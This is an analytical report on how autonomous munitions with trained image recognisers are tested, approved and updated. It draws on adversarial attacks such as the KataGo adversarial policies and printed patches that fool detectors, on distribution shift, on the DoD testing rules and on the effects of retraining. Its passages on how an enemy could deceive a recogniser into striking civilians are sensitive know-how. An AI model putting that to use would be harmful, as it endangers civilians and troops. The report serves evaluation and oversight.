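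People also make this kind of mistake with little help from automation. Newdick recounts how two American fighter pilots flew past a pair of US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994, took them for Iraqi gunships and shot them down, killing 26 people. Task & Purpose describes a navy inquiry into the cruiser *Gettysburg*, whose crew mistook two returning American jets for anti-ship missiles in December 2024, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. A reviewer can fairly compare an automated weapon with the people and weapons it would replace if the figures for both come from similar settings.

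### An opponent who searches for weaknesses

Nobody was trying to deceive the Patriot in either shooting. The directive also calls for weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries". Its glossary does not define the term, which ordinarily means opponents who study how a weapon behaves and change what they do in response. Under a separate provision, the military services must make AI-enabled weapons resilient against "adversarial attacks and spoofing".

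Random trials are poor evidence of whether an enemy can cause unintended engagements, because they measure the average error rather than the worst case. Suppose one scene in 100,000 always makes the munition's recogniser fail. A random sample of 10,000 scenes has only about a 10% chance of including one. Such scenes would add just 0.001 percentage points to the average error, even if it were measured perfectly, but an enemy who discovers how to create them can make the recogniser fail every time.

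Experiments with the board game Go show how large the difference can be. KataGo, a program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat a frozen version of KataGo. These adversaries could run KataGo on any position but could not read its internal values. They learned which moves led to wins by playing against it repeatedly, starting with weaker versions.

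The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, by getting KataGo to end games too early. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a fixed rule to KataGo that prevented this, and searched again. The new adversary exploited a different weakness, getting KataGo to lose a large ring of stones. It won all 1,048 games against the protected version without look-ahead, and 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

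Both adversaries played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but they beat KataGo by steering it into positions that it evaluated incorrectly. KataGo's excellent record against strong players had not revealed this weakness. Human experts learned to use the ring trick without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman programs. Training KataGo further against the attack did not remove the basic weakness.

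In some ways, an attack would be harder on a battlefield than in Go. Wang and colleagues' adversaries could practise against an exact copy as often as they liked, while an enemy would first have to capture a munition or build something similar to its recogniser. Dust and changing light, which Go does not have, could also spoil a trick. These obstacles do not rule out an attack, because the ring trick worked on programs that the adversary had never trained against.

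*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar effect with cameras. Printed patterns designed against two image detectors also degraded the performance of other detectors, and the effect persisted when the researchers placed the patterns in real scenes. Keeping the munition's recogniser secret would therefore give only partial protection.

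It is hard to measure how well a recogniser resists such patterns outdoors. *AdvScene* (2026) criticises evaluations that rely on a limited set of photographs, because viewpoint, distance and light all change the result. It proposes testing one fixed pattern under controlled changes of view in a computer reconstruction of a real scene. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) says that earlier research on artificial patterns ignored the natural noise in real images. A pattern or defence that works in a few photographs may fail when the camera is on a moving aircraft. Much of the research concerns roads, traffic signs and people, so it is only indirect evidence about a munition circling over desert.

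If testers imitate such an enemy and find no failures, the value of that result depends on how thoroughly they searched. The researchers found KataGo's ring weakness with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, but a team with much less computing might have missed it and reported that the program was safe. Reviewers should therefore ask what the testers knew about the recogniser, what they were allowed to change in the scene, and how long they searched. For some models, engineers can prove that certain small changes to an image will not alter the result, but an enemy can make larger changes.

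### Deception meant to cause an incident

An enemy can use deception to hide its tanks or to make the munition strike something else. If the munition fails to find a hidden tank, it misses a target but does not cause an unintended engagement. The criterion is meant to prevent the second outcome, such as a strike on a bus or an allied vehicle. A test programme that measures only how well the recogniser finds camouflaged tanks would not measure this risk.

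In its June letter on the directive, Senator Gallego's office asked how the department was balancing rapid adoption against foreign manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". It also asked whether the department had assessed the resulting threat to American bases abroad, and set a 26 June deadline for answers.

An enemy with this aim needs only one success, at a time and place of its choosing. If a trick has a 10% chance of working on the munition in each flight, an enemy who tries it on 20 separate flights has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The munition might still have a good average record, because most of its flights would not involve the trick.

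Testers should therefore report attempts to redirect the munition separately from attempts to hide targets from it. They also need to record what it hit. If the commander wanted to hit only real tanks, a strike on a plywood decoy and a strike on a bus full of people each count as one unintended engagement under the definition. A count alone would not show how much their consequences differ, and the directive asks developers to minimise the consequences of failures as well as their probability.

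## What counts as realistic testing

A failure rate is useful to a reviewer only if testers measured it in conditions like those in which troops will use the weapon. A realistic test resembles use in the respects that affect the result, since no test can copy a war in every detail and most details would make no difference. For the hypothetical munition's fuze, these respects include the shock of impact but not the colour of the target. For the whole munition, they probably include the terrain, the weather, the camera, clutter such as wrecks and farm machinery, civilian traffic and jamming. They also include an opposing force free to use nets and decoys, and ordinary crews with little time to decide.

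With conventional software, engineers can read the program to find out which test conditions need to match real use. The Harpy, for example, compares radar signals with a library, so testers can ignore the colour of the ground. In a munition that uses a trained image recogniser, any pixel can affect the result, and training determines how. Testers may leave out something the recogniser depends on because neither they nor its makers know that it matters.

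Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how large this effect can be. Researchers have tested recognisers for more than 25 years on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and modern networks identify the right vehicle about 99% of the time. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground around where the vehicle had been, and trained a network on what remained. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers had known since 2004 that the ground in MSTAR's training images resembles the ground in its test images, but someone planning a field trial of a tank recogniser would be unlikely to consider the ground.

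### Distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when a model meets data in service that follow a different statistical distribution from its training data, as *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) defines it. Write x for an image, y for its correct label and p for how often something occurs. The images and labels in a data set then follow

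p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y),

where p(y | x) is the chance that label y is correct for image x, and p(x | y) is how often objects with label y produce image x. In practice, the inputs, the proportions of targets or the meaning of the labels can change.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the 95% and 1% figures | How testers could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: p(x) changes, p(y \| x) does not | Snow, a new camera, a new kind of net | Either may change, by an unknown amount | Compare new images with the training images |
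| Proportions of targets: p(y) changes, p(x \| y) does not | The tanks leave and the tractors stay | None, but a larger share of strikes will be wrong | Count the vehicles in the area |
| Meaning of labels: p(y \| x) changes | An ally starts to use the same type of tank as the enemy | The figures still describe the old labels | Ask people who know the situation |

If only the proportions of targets and other objects change, reviewers can recalculate the share of wrong strikes from the old error rates without another trial. If the inputs change, reviewers need new trials because they cannot calculate the new error rates from the old ones. If the meaning of a label changes, more images with the old labels will not help, because the recogniser gives a tank the same score whichever army owns it. These changes often happen together, as at harvest time, when there are more tractors on the roads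 and more dust in the air.

### How much accuracy recognisers lose

In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. The program first received data from one sensor, which viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was "accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

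These figures are a general's spoken summary. Defense One does not give a sample size or define accuracy, and the 90% could be the program's average score or the share of its answers that it marked as confident. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account does not show which change caused the errors. It is still a reason not to rely on a high confidence threshold for safety. If 100 objects each score about 0.9 and only 25 are real targets, a munition with a threshold of 0.8 would treat the other 75 as targets too.

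Other experiments have separated these changes. Shaya used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of radar images that covers 40 models of civilian vehicle. A network trained on two simple scenes identified 96.8% of the vehicles in other images from those scenes, but only 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes. When Shaya hid most of the background in both training and testing, accuracy in the factory, urban and woodland scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. Most of the loss remained, either because the vehicles themselves looked different or because the square left visible around each vehicle still included some ground.

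In another experiment, Shaya changed only the radar's downward viewing angle. Networks trained at a single angle identified 83% to 89% of vehicles at that angle. The average fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, to 39% at 30°, and to 26% at 45°. Results at 15° ranged from about 37% to 72%, so a reviewer could not treat a gap of that size as safe. Training at more angles did not help if the total number of images stayed the same.

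Adding training images can even make some results worse. Shaya gave the network images at the test angle for all but a few vehicles. At a 45° gap, it identified only 9% of the vehicles without these images, compared with 22% when no vehicle had them. It mostly mistook those vehicles for ones that had the images. The munition's makers might similarly teach the recogniser that snow is a sign of a tank by adding winter images of tanks but none of tractors.

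Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint. Telling 40 civilian models apart is harder than telling armoured vehicles from everything else, so the munition would probably lose less accuracy.

Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, studied how to find vehicles in infrared images from drones, a task closer to the munition's. They scored detectors from 0 to 100 on a measure that rewards finding vehicles, locating them accurately and avoiding false alarms. Detectors trained on three collections of infrared images scored 50.8 on a fourth, which looked similar, and 25.6 on a fifth, where the drones flew at 5 to 20 m, far lower than in the training collections. The researchers then used a generative model to turn colour photographs from the new settings into artificial infrared images. Adding these to the training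 data raised the scores to 60.1 and 38.4, still below what real infrared images from those settings would have given.

A larger or more general model does not reliably solve the problem. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of landmine detectors, larger models did not consistently perform better, and the ranking of the detectors changed in unfamiliar conditions. A ministry that chose a supplier by its score on familiar images could therefore buy the less robust product. Shaya tested a large model trained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the background more than an ordinary network did, although the two scored almost the same on complete images. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested general detectors that look for whatever a user describes in words. The best scored 0.53 out of 1 on the easiest set of aerial images, and results were worse on harder sets.

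### What each kind of test can show

The easiest test uses a test set like the one behind the munition's 95% and 1%, which measures performance on images similar to those used in training. Reviewers need to check that the makers kept the test images separate from the training images. If the makers photograph a tank from 100 directions and set aside 30 of the pictures at random, nearly every test picture will closely resemble one in the training set. It is better to set aside all the pictures from certain places, days and cameras. Reviewers can also ask for Shaya's control, in which engineers cover the vehicle in every picture and train a copy of the network on what remains visible. If the copy still separates tanks from tractors, the backgrounds contain clues that the original network may be using.

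Field trials can include things that stored images cannot, such as jamming, tired crews and an opposing force that changes its tactics. Testers learn most from these trials when they vary several conditions at once according to a plan. Suppose a munition detects 95% of tanks on a clear day at noon, 92% in dust and 90% in low sun. A team that changed one condition at a time would expect about 87% in dust and low sun together. If the real figure is 60%, the team can find that out only by flying in both conditions at once.

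The Air Force case had three changes, so a full plan would have covered eight combinations (two sensors, two angles, and one missile or several). Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten conditions with two settings each give 1,024 combinations. However, six well-chosen flights are enough to include every possible pair of settings at least once. This method, called combinatorial testing, can find a severe weakness that appears when two conditions coincide, but six flights are too few to establish a failure rate.

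A test plan covers only the conditions that someone thought to list, and for a learned component the list is probably incomplete. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing locations at random within each combination of conditions. If all the dusty flights were at one range and all the clear ones at another, testers couldn't tell whether dust or some other difference between the ranges had affected the results. Existing image collections often have this fault. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) criticises a leading collection because its images are concentrated in certain places and periods, which makes it hard to work out why a detector failed.

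Engineers can also connect the munition's real computer to a simulator that feeds it images and responds when it steers. This shows whether the recogniser works on the hardware that will fly. Makers often compress a model to fit a small computer, and compression can change its scores. The test can also show the effect of processing delays. If scoring an image takes 0.2 seconds and the munition flies at 40 m a second, it travels 8 m before the score is ready. Using real hardware does not correct for unrealistic simulated images.

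Combat is more realistic than any trial, but its records are incomplete because crews seldom learn everything that a munition hit or ignored. Commanders also choose when to launch, so a good record may come from easy missions, and the enemy's methods may have changed since those missions. A weapon has no combat record when it is first reviewed for approval, unless its recognition software has already flown over the fighting on another aircraft.

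### Validating a simulation

Simulators can quickly produce snow, smoke and crowds of civilians on demand. The makers of Salsa, a program that simulates radar images, report in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) that it generated 21,600 images in under ten minutes on one graphics card. Simulated images may still not resemble real ones closely enough. According to the same paper, slow, careful simulators do not cover the full variety of real measurements, and the output of fast, oversimplified ones may not overlap with those measurements at all.

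Looking right to a person is a poor guide to whether a simulation is realistic enough for testing, because a recogniser can respond to artefacts that a person would ignore, such as a repeated texture, a very clean edge around a vehicle or the absence of camera noise. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) used carefully simulated copies of MSTAR images and noted that their backgrounds were more benign than those in the measured images. A network that can identify a vehicle from the ground around it could easily learn from such a difference.

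The risk is greatest when the makers train and test on images from the same simulator. If the simulator draws every tank with a slightly sharper outline than every tractor, the recogniser could learn that difference, score almost perfectly in the simulator and fail over a real field. Eker and colleagues avoided this by training partly on artificial images but testing on real ones. A simulator may also get the physical effects of infrared wrong. For example, a tank that has just arrived and one parked since dawn can look the same in a colour photograph but very different in infrared, because the first has a hot engine.

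To validate a simulation for testing, engineers can compare the recogniser's results on real scenes and simulated copies of them. Suppose testers film 200 tanks and rebuild each scene in the simulator. The recogniser detects 160 of the real tanks and 160 of the simulated ones. The averages match at 80%, but the testers also have to check whether it detects the same tanks:

| | Detected in simulation | Missed in simulation |
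|---|---|---|
| Detected in reality | 130 | 30 |
| Missed in reality | 30 | 10 |

The two results agree in 140 of the 200 scenes, or 70%. Two unrelated sets of results with the same averages would agree in about 68% of scenes by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). This simulator therefore predicts almost nothing about which tanks the munition will miss, and testers should not use it to find out how snow or smoke would affect the munition.

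A better match between the simulator and reality would justify more trust, but only near the conditions that the testers compared. They can check further by leaving a condition such as fog out of the comparison, using the simulator to predict the result, and then flying in real fog. The comparison is valid only for the recogniser they used, since another might respond to different artefacts. The number of simulated images is not evidence of how good the match is, so a million runs without a failure can support a very low failure rate in the simulated world while leaving the real rate unknown.

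### What American test guidance asks

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, contains the main American rules on operational testing of learned components. It concentrates on supervised learning, or training on labelled examples, which is how the munition's recogniser was produced. It does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, but the department planned to extend the manual to both as test methods for them matured.

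The manual distinguishes four data sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second, called the "validation" set, a different sense of the word from validating a weapon or a simulator. They share the third, a test set, with the government's testers. The fourth is an independent test set that the developers never see and that contains no images from the other three. It must represent operational conditions, allow for erroneous inputs and include examples unlike the training data.

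This requirement could have exposed the weakness in the Air Force recogniser before anyone relied on it, if the independent set had included views from overhead. But it leaves testers wide discretion over what the set contains. Suppose the munition's recogniser detects 95% of tanks in familiar conditions and 60% in new ones. If a fifth of the independent set shows new conditions, the overall detection rate is 88%, and if half of it does, the rate is about 78%. A reviewer should ask for the two results separately. The manual also allows the independent set to consist entirely of synthetic data, so a programme could comply without testing its recogniser on any new photographs from the field.

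Testers must also define when they have tested enough. The manual's examples include measures of how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely the test data match the place of use, but it sets no pass mark for either. Such measures are a sensible approach to distribution shift, but they usually compare features chosen in advance, which may not include the one the recogniser relies on.

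Some of its other requirements go beyond images. Testers must evaluate the model as part of the whole weapon, including the effects of compression, and examine whether users can predict what the system will do, even outside the conditions in which its makers expected it to work. Survivability and lethality tests must include attempts to deceive the model or corrupt its data. Simulations need formal validation, with attention to how faithfully they represent the system and its environment.

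Testers can do little of this without the developers' help. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many methods from AI research do not suit military programmes, because the organisations that build the systems are separate from the government organisations that test them. The manual addresses this by requiring programme managers to give testers access to the training data and technical specifications, and it calls for contracts to cover access to the trained models. If a ministry signs a contract without such a clause, its testers may be unable to investigate the errors they count.

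In February 2025, the department published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). It is guidance, which ranks below the instructions and manuals that set requirements for programmes. Two researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, Jordan and Sparrow (2025), included synthetic data and the visibility of models among the subjects of their presentation, *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, and invited people to help with a second version. In September 2025, the department added a companion volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

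### Who does the testing

DOT&E, the office that issued the operational testing manual, lost most of its staff less than six months later. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilian posts and 15 military personnel in the memorandum *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of good systems to troops. He also ended contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

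Accounts differ on how large the office had been. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had 82 civilian and 12 military staff. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, so the office has recovered to about half its earlier size. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) puts the starting figure at 126. The land warfare area, which might well handle a munition like the hypothetical one, went from 19 posts to 5. The office also closed its directorate for emerging technologies.

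The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. The cuts do not account for the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing and the department had cancelled others. The office covers a smaller share of the "middle tier", a fast route for prototypes and early fielding. In February 2026 it oversaw 15 of about 110 such programmes. Its staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some legally required tests.

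The manual applies to every acquisition route, but it requires DOT&E to approve exceptions only for programmes on DOT&E's oversight list. For a munition that is not on the list, the service that wants the weapon could decide what counts as realistic testing. GAO's auditors concluded that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings, but they did not report a confirmed case.

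By August 2026 DOT&E had also removed its reports from public view, including material that had been available for years, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official said that adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That concern is plausible, but it is a better reason to withhold particular findings than the whole collection, and the law requires the office to publish its annual reports.

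Other organisations may take over much of the testing of autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new drone headquarters. It should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent. The Pentagon's portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who is leading the project, will probably handle developmental testing, according to the National Law Review. A joint task force would take on operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. Congress had not settled the final text in late November, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported. It is unclear how much oversight DOT&E would have of the new command's tests.

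### Speed and independence

Hegseth summarised the argument for speed in November 2025, when he said the department meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", meaning it would accept a greater chance of buying a poor weapon so that troops spend less time without a good one. The leaders of the new project, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October 2026 that the department would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in quantity. They added that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

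If an enemy changes its decoys and jamming every few months, a two-year test programme may accurately measure a weapon's performance against methods the enemy has already abandoned. Exercises let ordinary crews use a weapon early, while engineers can still change it. A formal trial with carefully prepared operators on a familiar range is slow and not especially realistic.

Supporters of independent testing argue that people under orders to deliver a weapon should not choose the conditions in which they test it. Senator Jack Reed called the cuts "reckless and damaging" and warned that they would expose troops to untested systems. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that money wasted on faulty weapons will far exceed the $300 million the department hopes to save each year. There is little evidence for either claim yet, because problems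 that testers miss may take years to appear.

The case for independent testing is stronger when a weapon has learned components. An outsider can often see that a missile test was easy, for example because the target flew straight and slowly. But two sets of tank photographs can look equally varied to a reviewer even though only one contains the background clues the recogniser relies on. The team that built the recogniser may choose that easier set without intending to mislead anyone, because it matches the conditions they prepared for.

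In 1951 the Air Force moved the testing of aircraft, missiles and other systems out of separate programmes and into one organisation, partly to reduce an unacceptable rate of aircraft accidents, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). That organisation still belonged to the service that wanted the aircraft, so testing can be separate from individual programmes without being fully independent.

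The need for speed is a convincing reason to test often and to involve ordinary crews early. It is a much weaker argument against having an independent office choose the conditions and judge the results, because independent testing need not take long. Once the office has collected and labelled a secret set of images, a computer can score a new recogniser on it in an afternoon. For field trials, the office could choose the places and appoint the leader of the opposing force, while the task force flies the munition.

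Even that limited role requires people who understand learned components, and DOT&E may not have enough of them. According to GAO's latest figures, the office has about one civilian post for every four programmes on its list, before it adds any from the new command. Congress could reverse some of the cuts. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

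## Retraining and updates after approval

Test results apply to the version of a weapon that testers examined. A munition with a trained recogniser will probably go through several versions, so reviewers need to know what their first approval covered before they can say whether an update needs a new approval.

The officials may have approved a design, meaning the camera, the code and the form of the model. Retraining changes none of these, so a retrained recogniser would stay within the approval. If they approved one particular set of internal values, the approval ends when the makers load another set. Or they may have approved the process by which the makers collect and label images, train the model and test it. Any recogniser that comes out of that process and passes its tests would then be acceptable. With older software, officials didn't have to choose between these, because the code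 fixed the behaviour. Directive 3000.09 has officials approve a weapon system but does not specify which of these they are approving.

An approval can also become outdated while the weapon stays the same. Suppose the enemy adopts a new camouflage net and the hypothetical munition's recogniser is frozen. The Department of Defense requires a new senior review for "modified versions" of an approved weapon, which, read literally, excludes an unchanged munition. The military services must still provide for monitoring to identify when a change in the design or the environment calls for more tests, and commanders must still use the weapon in a way that is consistent with its testing and approval. The new net could therefore lead to more tests without a new senior review.

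A model that learns in use gives reviewers no fixed version to approve. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a 2026 survey of language-model agents that update themselves, warns that an update aimed at one task may change behaviour outside the intended scope. Image recognisers differ from language models, but the same could happen to a munition that adjusted itself to new camouflage netting and began to accept lorries under tarpaulins as targets. If the munition stored its images and its makers retrained the model afterwards, testers would at least have a version to examine before the next launch.

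### Operating states and the transition matrix

After initial operational testing, the directive requires testers to check that later software changes have not degraded "critical safety features" and to identify any new operating states. An operating state is "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", and the state transition matrix describes the system's ability to move from one state to another. If DOT&E directs it, each new or revised state gets its own tests, and changes to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole weapon.

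The invented munition could have four states, with these conditions for moving between them:

| From | To search | To track | To attack | To abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Stays while nothing of vehicle size is in view | Object of vehicle size comes into view | Never | Fuel low or boundary reached |
| Track | Object lost, or its score stays below 0.8 | Stays while scoring continues | Score of at least 0.8 | Fuel low or boundary reached |
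| Attack | Never | Never | Continues to impact | Boundary reached |
| Abort | Never | Never | Never | Continues until the flight ends |

In hand-written software, a reviewer can read every condition in such a table. The Harpy attacks when it detects a radar that matches one in its library, so adding a radar changes a list the reviewer can inspect. The munition attacks when an object reaches a certain score, and the table does not show which objects will reach it.

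Suppose the makers retrain the recogniser to find tanks under the new net. The old version gave a tractor towing a slurry tanker a score of 0.35, and the new version gives it 0.86. That is above the threshold of 0.8, so the munition will now attack a tractor that it used to ignore, even though all 16 cells of the table, including the threshold, are unchanged and there are no new operating states.

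If a programmer adds a fifth state in which the munition circles once more before it attacks, the matrix gains a row and a column. This could lead to new tests of the whole weapon, although the change probably makes the weapon safer. The two specific triggers in the directive would apply to this change but not to the dangerous one.

The drafters probably did not mean the operating state to include the internal values, because nobody could write out a matrix for states that consist of millions of numbers. The phrase "a variable or vector" is broad enough to include them, though, and reading it that way might close the gap, since every retraining would then create a new state.

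The retrained recogniser still needs testing, because the directive applies to "any further changes" and testers must look for "other relevant changes" as well as new states. The difficulty is deciding how much to test. With ordinary code, engineers can trace which parts of a program depend on the part they altered, and retest only those. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) points out that engineers have no comparable guarantee when learned values change, so they have to find out by experiment whether their method of choosing tests misses anything.

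The directive leaves another gap by not defining "critical safety features". For this munition, the recogniser's accuracy is a safety feature, because between launch and impact tractor drivers are protected mainly by the recogniser's rejection of tractors as targets. Without a definition, a programme manager could wrongly argue that the boundary and fuel rules are safety features but the recogniser's accuracy is a matter of performance.

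### When a retrained weapon "substantially differs"

The directive requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those covered by the earlier approval. The review takes place before formal development and again before fielding.

The munition with the retrained recogniser has the same code, mission, desert setting and class of target as before. The new camouflage net is a countermeasure, but the programme office could reasonably reply that the first approval already allowed for nets. Whether the munition needs a new review then depends mostly on whether its algorithms differ from those first approved.

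If "algorithm" means the code and the form of the model, retraining does not change it. If it means the complete rule that turns an image into a score, every retraining changes it, and the reviewers must decide whether the change is substantial. The second reading fits the directive better. Elsewhere the directive requires tests to show that a weapon's "autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so its drafters apparently thought that new data could change an algorithm.

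Reviewers still have to decide what "substantially" means. They could measure how often the two versions decide differently, but even a small share of changed decisions can matter a great deal. Suppose the new version changes its decision on 0.5% of images. If those images are scattered among odd camera angles, the weapon is much the same, but if they all show buses, it will behave very differently when used near a road.

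The service that wants an update is the first to judge whether it needs a new approval, because services submit weapons for review. The directive's working group can advise on whether a weapon needs approval, but only when a service asks, and a service under pressure to deliver has little reason to ask. It would be better for the first approval to list the changes that require a new one, before any service has an update waiting.

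The directive sets a lower threshold for legal review, at least in its wording. The services must ensure legal review of an intended "acquisition, procurement, or modification", even if the modification is not substantial. Read literally, this covers every retraining. In most cases lawyers would probably do a short check, which is sensible if it includes the new test results.

### Better on average and newly wrong

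A new version with a lower error rate can still fail where the old one succeeded. Suppose version 1 of a recogniser is wrong on 5% of cases and version 2 on 4%. On 10,000 labelled images, that is 500 errors and 400 errors. The totals are compatible with very different updates:

| | Old errors corrected | Old errors that remain | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| Intermediate case | 200 | 300 | 100 |
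| Worst case | 500 | 0 | 400 |

In the worst case, version 2 corrects every old mistake but makes 400 new ones, so 4% of all cases are newly wrong. If the old errors were all missed tanks and the new ones were all buses accepted as targets, unintended engagements would rise from none to 400 even though accuracy improved.

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, trained two large image classifiers on the same photographs, with the same method but different starting values. Both were right 78.3% of the time, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one with the other would make about 5.2% of cases newly wrong, with no gain in accuracy. Even when they replaced a much older network with a far more accurate one, about 3% of cases were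 newly wrong.

To compare updates with different error rates, Yan and colleagues divide the share of newly wrong cases by the share expected if the two models made their mistakes independently. For the versions in the table, the expected share is 0.95 × 0.04, or 3.8%. In one of their experiments, which retrained the same network, the actual share was about 30% of the expected one. At the same ratio, about 1.2% of cases here would be newly wrong, which is between the best case and the worst. This is only a rough guide for a weapon, because their networks sorted photographs into many categories.

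Later studies found the same problem after other kinds of update. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, examined what happens when engineers add new categories to a classifier, as the munition's makers might do so that it could also find rocket launchers. After ordinary retraining, 9.15% of cases from the old categories were newly wrong, and the best method they tried reduced this to about 6%. In another comparison, the error rate on the old categories fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of cases were still newly wrong. They also note that an update can reverse answers in which the old model had high confidence, so a reviewer cannot assume that it affects only borderline objects.

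*Alteron* (2026), a small pilot with text classifiers, found that a version could be better overall but fail more often on inputs where its decision should have stayed the same. Storing the model's numbers less precisely, a common form of compression, caused only one flagged regression in that pilot. An update can also make a recogniser easier to deceive. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes attacks that fooled the new model but not the old one. Testers therefore need to repeat both their accuracy tests and their deception tests after an update.

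#### Finding and reducing new errors

Testers can find many of the new errors cheaply. *RADE* (2026), a framework for language-model systems, measures the share of inputs on which two consecutive versions decide differently. Write g₁(x) and g₂(x) for the two decisions on image x. The measure is

D = probability that g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x).

When a recogniser only accepts or rejects, every changed decision is either a new error or a corrected one, so D is the sum of the two. In the intermediate case above, the versions disagree on 300 of the 10,000 images, and people need to check only those 300 to find all 100 new errors. Testers don't need labels to compute D, so they can run both versions on unsorted camera footage.

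When labels are scarce, testers can also prioritize their test cases. *RiskBlend* (2026) ranks them so that those most likely to reveal a new error come first.

Makers can reduce new errors in several ways. Yan and colleagues trained the new model with a penalty that grows as its scores move away from the old model's, with extra weight on cases the old model got right. The share of newly wrong cases fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the scores of many networks cut the share of newly wrong cases further, to 1.70%, but the combined model was about 16 times as large as a single network, which may be too much for a small aircraft. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) blended the internal values of the old and new models and reported fewer new errors without losing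 the new model's gain in accuracy.

These methods preserve the old model's correct answers regardless of how it reached them, which is a drawback for a weapon. If version 1 recognised tanks partly by the sand around them, a version 2 that stays close to version 1 may also rely on the sand and fail in the same way when the ground changes.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Approving the training process means assuming that it will keep producing recognisers that behave alike. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested that assumption in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. Random choices, such as the starting values for training, then determine which model the makers get.

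The researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. The 50 models scored almost identically on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers tested them on degraded copies of the images, the scores varied more. On heavily pixelated copies, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's rank on the standard test did not reliably predict its rank on the degraded images.

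The models' scores differed much less under some conditions. The standard deviation was 0.3 points when the researchers changed the brightness and 0.2 on a set of photographs with unusual backgrounds and angles. But models with similar average scores can still disagree about individual images. Two of the models gave different answers on about half of those unusual photographs, compared with 16% of the images in the standard test.

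D'Amour and colleagues still found the effect when they repeated the experiment with 30 copies of a much larger classifier, first trained on a huge collection of photographs. On images with badly reduced contrast, the copies' accuracy varied about 20 times as much as on the standard test.

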